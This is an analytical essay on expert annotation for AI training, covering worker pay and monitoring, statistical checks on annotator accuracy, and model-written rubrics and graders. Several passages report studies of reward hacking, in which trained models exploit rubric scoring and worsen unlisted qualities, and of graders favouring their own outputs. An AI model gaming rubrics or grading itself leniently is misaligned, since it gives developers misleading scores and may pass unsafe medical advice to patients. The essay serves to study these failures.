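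Judging by Mercor's own figures, few of its workers probably earn these rates full-time. It claimed to pay out about $2 million a day at an average of $86 an hour, or about 163,000 hours of work a week. It also said that 30,000 people worked each week, so each worked between five and six hours on average.

Dzieza attributes the irregular hours to the way developers buy data. If a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, for example, a data company recruits chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, then wait while the developer tests its effect on the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, want only organic chemists, or stop buying. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined and was then cancelled. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay quoted by Longreads, describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four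 platforms between February and April 2026.

The interruptions make it hard for workers to build a past record, and confidentiality limits their use of whatever record they have. Workers often don't know which developer they are working for, and their contracts let them describe the work only in general terms. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this confidentiality keeps pay down, because people can't prove what they have done. It must also keep the next buyer from seeing the evidence that Goldman considers most useful. A pharmacist who has written 200 excellent rubrics for one company may be able to offer the next one only her licence and an interview as evidence of her skill.

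### When the expert hands over a model's work

Marketplaces monitor their workers closely. At Mercor, a program called Insightful tracked working time to the second and could mark some of it unproductive, which could reduce a worker's pay. Companies told Dzieza they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, which all the companies strictly forbid.

One retail expert's job was to write requests that a model would fail, along with the criteria for a good answer. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring, asked two chatbots how to make her request too hard for them, and had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Every check on her background would have confirmed her retail experience, but the project still received a chatbot's knowledge instead of the knowledge it had paid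 for.

Such a task may still be usable if the model fails it and the criteria are sound. The damage is greater when an expert uses a chatbot to decide what a good answer is, because the developer then pays a specialist's rate for judgments that models can already produce. If several experts consult the same chatbot, they will also agree with each other where it is wrong. People in the industry describe keeping AI-written work out as a constant battle, but nobody knows how much gets through because undetected cases can't be counted.

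Time pressure also distorts the records of hours worked. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris paused the timer while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over, because people who admitted to exceeding the target tended to disappear from the project. Anyone planning the next batch from his recorded hours would have set the target too low. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as a project went on. One Mercor project that paid $21 an hour for tagging videos ended and then reappeared at $16. Mercor's spokesperson answered that this is project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

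Simple measures of output can also mislead. A linguist who had written three or four rubrics a week for a year was writing barely one by late 2025. Everyone else on the project had slowed down in the same way, because the model had improved and there were fewer questions it couldn't answer. A manager looking only at the linguist's numbers might have concluded that he had lost interest.

### Checks on the work itself

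A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing the work people submit instead of relying on who they are. One method is to hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose a careful pharmacist judges 95% of replies correctly and a careless one 80%. If the developer includes 20 known items and requires 17 correct answers, the careful pharmacist passes 98% of the time, but the careless one still passes 41% of the time. With 50 known items and a pass mark of 45, the careful pharmacist passes 96% of the time and the careless one 5%.

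At five minutes per reply, 50 seeded items take each pharmacist about four hours, a small share of her work if she will mark thousands. For judgements like GDPval's, 50 items would take more than a week, and few comparisons would have a known answer. Seeding therefore works best for short, factual verdicts. A trusted specialist can produce the items with little work by inserting a serious mistake into a sound reply, much as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs for CriticGPT to find. But planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, and annotators who learn to recognize them will take care only when they think they are being tested.

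The method also depends on the answer key being correct. If a developer included the ampule question from Humanity's Last Exam among its seeded questions, with the recorded answer of one hour, it would fail pharmacists who knew that answer was wrong and keep those who shared the contributor's mistake.

When no answer is known, a second expert can check the first by solving the task without seeing the first expert's solution. Suppose two pharmacists each answer 90% of questions correctly, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. They will then agree on about 81% of questions, and only about one in 800 of the agreed answers will be wrong. This is a much stronger check than having the second pharmacist read and approve the first one's solution.

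But suppose that 5% of the questions contain a trap, such as the misleading slide about ampules, that catches both pharmacists. They give the same wrong answer to each of these questions, so the check removes none of these errors. It still removes nearly all the ordinary mistakes, but about 6% of the answers on which the two agree are now wrong.

Adjudication, in which a third expert settles the cases where two others differ, has the same limitation. In this example, the third pharmacist would see only about 18% of the questions, which keeps the cost down, but she would never see a trap, because the first two had agreed on it. A developer has a better chance of catching traps if it also sends her a random sample of agreed answers. A hundred such answers would contain about six shared mistakes. She will find those only if she knows something the others don't, so it makes sense to choose someone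 who trained elsewhere, or to require her to check the original standard instead of relying on memory.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each judge is without knowing the correct answers. Their example used anaesthetists' assessments of patients before surgery. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict. It then scores each judge against these answers, recalculates the answers with extra weight on the more accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. When judges label AI replies as safe or unsafe, it can estimate each judge's error rate separately for safe and unsafe replies.

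A simplified case shows why agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose that pharmacists A, B and C mark the same replies as safe or unsafe, that each is equally accurate on both kinds, and that their mistakes are independent. If *a*ᵢ is the accuracy of pharmacist *i*, then for any two of them

2 × (share of replies on which *i* and *j* agree) − 1 = (2*a*ᵢ − 1) × (2*a*ⱼ − 1)

Call 2*a*ᵢ − 1 the pharmacist's skill, *s*ᵢ, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Suppose that A and B agree on 86% of replies, A and C on 63.5%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their skills are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.24, and A's skill follows from these:

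*s*ᴀ² = (0.72 × 0.27) / 0.24 = 0.81

So *s*ᴀ is 0.9, which means A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 65% for C. If A then marks a reply unsafe while B and C mark it safe, a majority vote would record it as safe. Weighted by accuracy, A's verdict favours "unsafe" by 19 to 1, and the other two together favour "safe" by about 17 to 1. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the reply has a 53% chance of being unsafe, so a developer would do well to get a fourth opinion before training on it.

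The agreement rates would be the same if the three were right 5%, 10% and 35% of the time, so the developer has to assume that its annotators do better than chance. It also needs them to judge some of the same replies. Two pharmacists alone provide only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to calculate two accuracies. With three, two verdicts per reply can be enough if the developer rotates the pairs, so that A and B judge some replies, A and C others, and B and C the rest.

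The most serious weakness is that the method assumes mistakes are independent. Suppose that A is still right 95% of the time, but that B and C now paste each reply into the same chatbot instead of judging it themselves. B and C are each right 70% of the time and agree with each other on 95% of replies, while A agrees with each of them on 68%. From these agreement rates, the simplified method estimates that A is right only 69% of the time and that B and C are each right 97% of the time. A developer that acted on these estimates would dismiss A, the only good pharmacist of the three, and promote B and C.

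A few dozen seeded items would expose this, as long as their answers didn't come from the same chatbot. Unusually high agreement between two people is also a reason to look at how they work. More elaborate versions of the model can allow for annotators whose errors are correlated, but they can't detect an error that every annotator makes, because it produces no disagreement for the calculation to use. Finding such an error takes information from outside the group, such as a measured outcome, an original source or a specialist who learned the subject another way.

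### What papers report about their annotators

People who use a dataset often can't tell which of these checks its makers carried out. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues examined papers about models trained to classify Twitter posts. They checked whether each paper reported who the labelers were, what qualifications and training they had, whether several of them labeled the same items independently, and how often they agreed. Papers differed widely in whether they reported this information. These were mostly academic projects on social media, where a general annotator can often do the job, and not reporting labelers' qualifications is a bigger gap when the labels concern drug interactions.

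The documentation for GDPval shows that a large developer can report a lot about its experts, including the careers of some of them. But HealthBench's data leave out the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess them.

Commercial training data usually reaches the public with much less information. Developers keep their purchases secret, suppliers hide the client's name from workers, and a worker who writes a rubric may never learn how it was used. A developer can still ask its supplier to identify each annotator by a code instead of a name, list their field and years of practice, and keep every original verdict alongside the final one. If the supplier delivers only the final labels, the developer can't calculate anyone's accuracy, see which experts always agree, or find the other rubrics written by a pharmacist who turns out to have been using a chatbot.

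## Whether models can write the criteria and do the grading

The companies that supply expert data forbid annotators from submitting a chatbot's work as their own. A developer could still have a chatbot write the rubrics and grade the answers, and save most of the experts' fees. How well this works depends on what the model leaves out of the rubric and whether anyone would notice the omissions.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

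A grader, usually a model, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion in the rubric. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe a common way to combine these verdicts:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

A negative result counts as 0. Suppose a pharmacist writes four criteria for replies to the patient on warfarin, and the model in training makes three attempts, all of which suggest paracetamol for her knee:

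| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +5 | met | met | met |
| Names signs of bleeding that need urgent help | +3 | met | not met | met |
| Warns that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | +4 | not met | met | met |
| Tells the patient to stop her warfarin | −6 | not met | not met | met |
| **Score with all four criteria** | | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
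| **Score without the paracetamol criterion** | | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Reply C meets every criterion, including the one that subtracts 6 points, so it scores (12 − 6) / 12 = 0.50. Training then compares the replies with each other using DeepSeek's formula, which gives A a weight of +0.27, B +1.07 and C −1.34, so the model becomes more likely to write replies like B.

A layperson would probably not think of the paracetamol criterion. Without it, A scores a perfect 1.00 and its weight rises to +1.22, while B's falls to 0. The model learns to recommend paracetamol without a warning, and nothing in the scores suggests that a criterion is missing.

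Even with all four criteria, C earns half marks for a reply that tells the patient to stop a drug she needs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one, and that training leads models to exploit this. Developers can prevent this with blockers like Cognition's, which fail a reply outright. Models also tend to do better on the easy criteria. On *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark from Alibaba, 11 leading models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 38.8% of those on the clinical content of the case.

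### Rubrics from physicians and rubrics from models

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much it matters who writes the rubric. They work at the data company Scale AI. They trained a small model on about 3,500 health conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others. A model did the grading throughout, and only the basis for the reward changed:

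| Basis for the reward in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on model-written rubrics worked slightly better than training on physicians' rubrics when the model writing them had seen a reference answer. This is more impressive because the test used physicians' criteria, which should have favoured the physicians' rubrics. But the gap of 1.1 points means little, since what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. The choice of model also mattered when the rubrics were written without a reference answer. Training on GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to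 the physicians' result.

Experts can put their knowledge into a rubric by writing one good reference answer, which takes less time than writing a list of criteria. But any mistakes in the answer carry over into the rubric. In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. The reference answer recommends about 150 units over four hours, and the rubric makes that figure essential. If the figure were wrong, every correct reply would lose points.

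A model may also write a rubric without catching an error in the prompt. One chemistry prompt asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model-written rubric includes explaining how immulcifiers work as an important criterion. A chemist would have corrected the question or thrown it out.

Models seem to be particularly weak at writing negative criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from the model-written rubrics, the score did not change. They suggest that writing useful negative criteria means anticipating the most common or serious mistakes, which often takes experience in the field.

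### How far the two kinds of rubric differ

Training scores show whether a rubric works, but not what it is missing. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared a model's criteria directly with physicians' criteria. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations without seeing any examples. About 56% of the criteria in each set had not even a loose match in the other. When a grader scored replies with both sets of rubrics, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.43.

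In one conversation, a woman is in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The model's rubric requires advice to transfer to a better-equipped facility and a list of warning signs, which is sensible but general. The physicians' rubric covers what to do if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby. It also deducts points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

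The model's rubric also gives negative points for good behaviour in half of its ten criteria, such as −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications". Since the grader adds up the points for every criterion met, a reply that did everything right would score zero. Such mistakes may explain why replies averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians'. A careful person with no medical training could have found and fixed them.

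However, a model's rubric can differ from the physicians' without being worse. In the same example, the physicians award 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, but deduct 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A model that left out one of these criteria might have written a better rubric.

Dhole and Agichtein addressed this by finding similar questions in the dataset and showing the model the physicians' rubrics for them. This cut the share of missed criteria to 41% and raised the correlation to 0.55, although the model repeated itself more. A developer could therefore pay a pharmacist once for a rubric about ibuprofen and warfarin, then reuse that rubric when it needs one about another painkiller.

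### Criteria that need attention more than training

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same pairs of replies and changed only the source of the rubric. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better reply 56% of the time with no rubric, 58% with its own and 85% with a human one. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own. Generating more rubrics didn't help, but two criteria from a human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75%.

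The researchers chose pairs in which the worse reply looked better, for instance by being longer or more confident, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary replies. Many of the missing criteria also needed no specialist. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a reply that assumed 3% scored higher. A general annotator could have noticed that the rate was missing, although the paracetamol warning takes a pharmacist.

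### Refining rubrics automatically

The strongest recent evidence for model-written rubrics comes from Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*. They work at Handshake AI, which sells expert-made training data. Their method has a model write five draft rubrics and tests each criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one:

value of a criterion = (share of strong answers that meet it) − (share of weak answers that meet it)

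The method keeps the draft rubric with the highest average value. It then adds criteria by searching the rejected drafts, rereading the prompt and looking for faults in answers that the current rubric would pass. Finally, it removes criteria that weak answers meet more often than strong ones, or that an evasive answer could meet.

Tkachenko and colleagues used Rubricon's rubrics to rank answers from eight models on tasks in finance, law, health and other areas. The average correlation with the rankings from expert rubrics was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method, so the rankings still differed substantially from the experts'. A model trained on Rubricon's rubrics also scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the rival's. That comparison didn't include a model trained on physicians' rubrics, so it shows only which automatic method was better.

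The formula can also undervalue a useful criterion that neither model meets. If neither the strong nor the weak model ever warns about paracetamol, the criterion requiring that warning has a value of 0 and lowers its draft's average, although it may be the most useful criterion in the draft. The method can recover it from a rejected draft, but only if some draft contained it.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics, which they say still saves a lot of time compared with writing them from scratch. Their employer has an interest in that advice, but *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, also supports it. The study compared model-written rubrics with a version that people had revised and found that the revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the revision mostly corrected criteria that were too vague or too easy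 to meet.

Experts can also contribute without writing or editing criteria. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, show a model a preferred and a rejected answer and ask for criteria that explain the difference. They keep a rubric only if a model using it picks the preferred answer. This would suit a lawyer who recognizes the better contract but can't say what makes it better. But reward models, not physicians, ranked the answers to the medical questions in their dataset, so the rankings added little new medical judgement.

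### Applying the criteria

Grading against an existing rubric is a narrower job than writing one. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random verdicts would reach 56% on that measure, so the grader beat chance by 10 percentage points and the professionals beat it by 15. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven themes.

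Models did less well when they had to apply professional guidelines to raw material. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 items in finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 64% to 69% accuracy. All four scored above 80% on contract clauses but below 50% on identifying the function of passages in court opinions. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average, but letting three models discuss their answers raised it.

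Newer models grade more like experts. In ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians each gave 82,500 verdicts on whether replies met given criteria. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Agreement averaged 0.77 between the two groups and 0.76 between GPT-5.1 and the physicians.

Models may already grade better than general annotators. Tkachenko and colleagues had people without the relevant training apply 367 criteria that experts had written for professional tasks. These annotators agreed with the experts' verdicts 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model.

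Training on experts' verdicts can improve these graders further. Zheng and colleagues trained a model of only eight billion parameters on about 52,000 physician verdicts. It agreed with both groups of physicians more closely than GPT-5.1 did, and more closely than the groups agreed with each other. On answers to college chemistry questions, a much older and smaller model trained on human grading reached 86.8% accuracy, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.7% with five graded examples and 78.0% with none.

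### Why expert-level agreement isn't enough

A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other can still be a much worse basis for training. Suppose three pharmacists and a model each give the wrong verdict on 7.5% of replies. The pharmacists' mistakes are scattered slips, whereas the model always accepts doses that are too high for patients with poor kidney function and makes no other mistakes. Any two pharmacists agree on about 86% of replies, and the model agrees with each pharmacist just as often.

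A majority vote of the three pharmacists would be wrong on 1.6% of replies, while three votes by the model would still be wrong on 7.5%. In training, the pharmacists' mistakes would mostly cancel out, but the model would reward the same dangerous dose every time.

GPT-5.1 was consistently stricter than the physicians in ClinConsensus. It agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, but it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The agreement figures don't show whether the model was too strict or the physicians too lenient. Using such a grader to compare models may do little harm, because its strictness affects them all, but using it to decide whether a model is good enough for patients would be riskier.

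Training also changes the replies that the grader sees. A grader may agree with physicians on ordinary replies but wrongly pass the unusual ones that a model learns to write to satisfy it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by having a stronger model from another family grade the same replies and tracking whether the gap between the two graders' scores grows. The paper acknowledges that the stronger model "is not ground truth".

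Better graders solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong graders using the rubric rated a trained model above its earlier version, but similarly strong graders preferred the earlier version when they compared replies without the rubric. Training had improved the qualities the rubric listed but made others worse, such as factual precision and conciseness.

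### When one model does everything

The objection to leaving experts out is that the process becomes circular. A model that lacks information about the interaction between paracetamol and warfarin will leave the warning out of its reply. If the same model writes the rubric, the rubric will lack that criterion, and if it also grades the reply, it won't mark it down for the omission. The scores will be consistent even though the warning is missing.

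Models also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on programming problems where tests could settle the correct verdict. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code. The ratio overstates the practical problem, because GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time and rarely made this mistake with other models' code. Most other models showed a much smaller bias, and a few showed none.

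On HealthBench, where tests can't determine the grade, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and one small model did so by nearly 11. This bias was stronger for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. On a test of instruction following, grading with a panel of different models reduced self-preference but did not remove it. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues had to use such a panel's grades as the standard, so they could not detect errors that all the models shared.

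Hiding who wrote an answer does little to stop models from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own more favourably than outside models did, and revealing who had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%. The models also favoured answers from other models in their family. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output even to better human work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that models similarly failed to recognize expert writing, and warns that training with such a grader encourages more of the poor writing it prefers.

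Model-written rubrics can still be useful despite these findings. A model may leave a fact out of a quick reply but include it when asked separately for criteria. A developer can also use one company's model to write the rubric and another's to grade. But different models are trained on much of the same text, so they may all miss a warning that is rare in that text.

### Whether experts can check a sample

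A common reply to the objection is that experts can audit a sample instead of writing or grading everything. This works well for frequent errors. If a grader gets 2% of verdicts wrong, an expert who checks 150 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if a dangerous mistake occurs in one reply in a thousand, she would have to check about 3,000 replies for the same chance, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

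A developer can audit more efficiently by choosing what to check. Replies with very high scores are worth checking because training pushes the model towards them. Criteria on which different models disagree are also worth checking, and Pombal and colleagues found that removing them reduced self-preference. But neither method guarantees that she will see a mistake that all the models share.

What the expert checks matters as much as how many replies she reads. Suppose a developer shows the pharmacist Reply A with the three-criterion rubric and asks whether the grader's verdicts are right. She would confirm all three, and the audit would record no errors. To find the missing warning, she has to read the reply and write down what she would change before she sees the rubric. Reviewing the rubric is often a better use of her time, since a developer may use one rubric to score hundreds of attempts.

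Developers of medical benchmarks still use experts for far more than auditing. For ClinConsensus, physicians wrote the cases and criteria, and another physician reviewed each case. Senior clinicians then audited a random fifth of the cases that remained.

### When the model is better than the expert

Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 of the benchmark's cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met 34% of the criteria. The 11 models met 40% to 52% across the whole benchmark, as graded by the stricter GPT-5.1. The comparison also disadvantaged the models because the researchers had removed cases that earlier models handled well. But with 30 criteria per case, the scoring rewards thorough answers, and a physician talking to a patient may reasonably say less.

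Physicians can list requirements that their own answers don't meet, and models can meet more of these requirements than the physicians do. Physicians may therefore still be useful for writing criteria or judging results even when a model writes better answers than they do. Methods that treat the expert's work as the example to copy stop being useful sooner. *Aligning Autoresearch*, for example, learns its criteria by looking for ways in which expert writing is better than the model's, and stops when it can't find any.

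Eventually a model may also judge better than the expert. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 95% of replies, a pharmacist does so on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 18.5% of replies, and those will include 85% of the model's mistakes. The model will still be right in about three-quarters of the disagreements, so a developer that always sided with the pharmacist would make the training data worse. Her disagreement is a useful reason to look further, for example in the original studies. If her mistakes come from the same textbooks as the model's, her disagreements will reveal fewer of the model's errors.

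Some disputes can only be settled by experiment. If the model and the pharmacist disagree about how much paracetamol is safe with warfarin, somebody has to give patients both drugs and measure how their blood clots. Models might design such a trial, but people with clinical training would still have to treat the patients and watch for bleeding. The results wouldn't show how much risk is acceptable for less knee pain, and a model that knows more pharmacology than the pharmacist has no better claim to decide that than the patient does.
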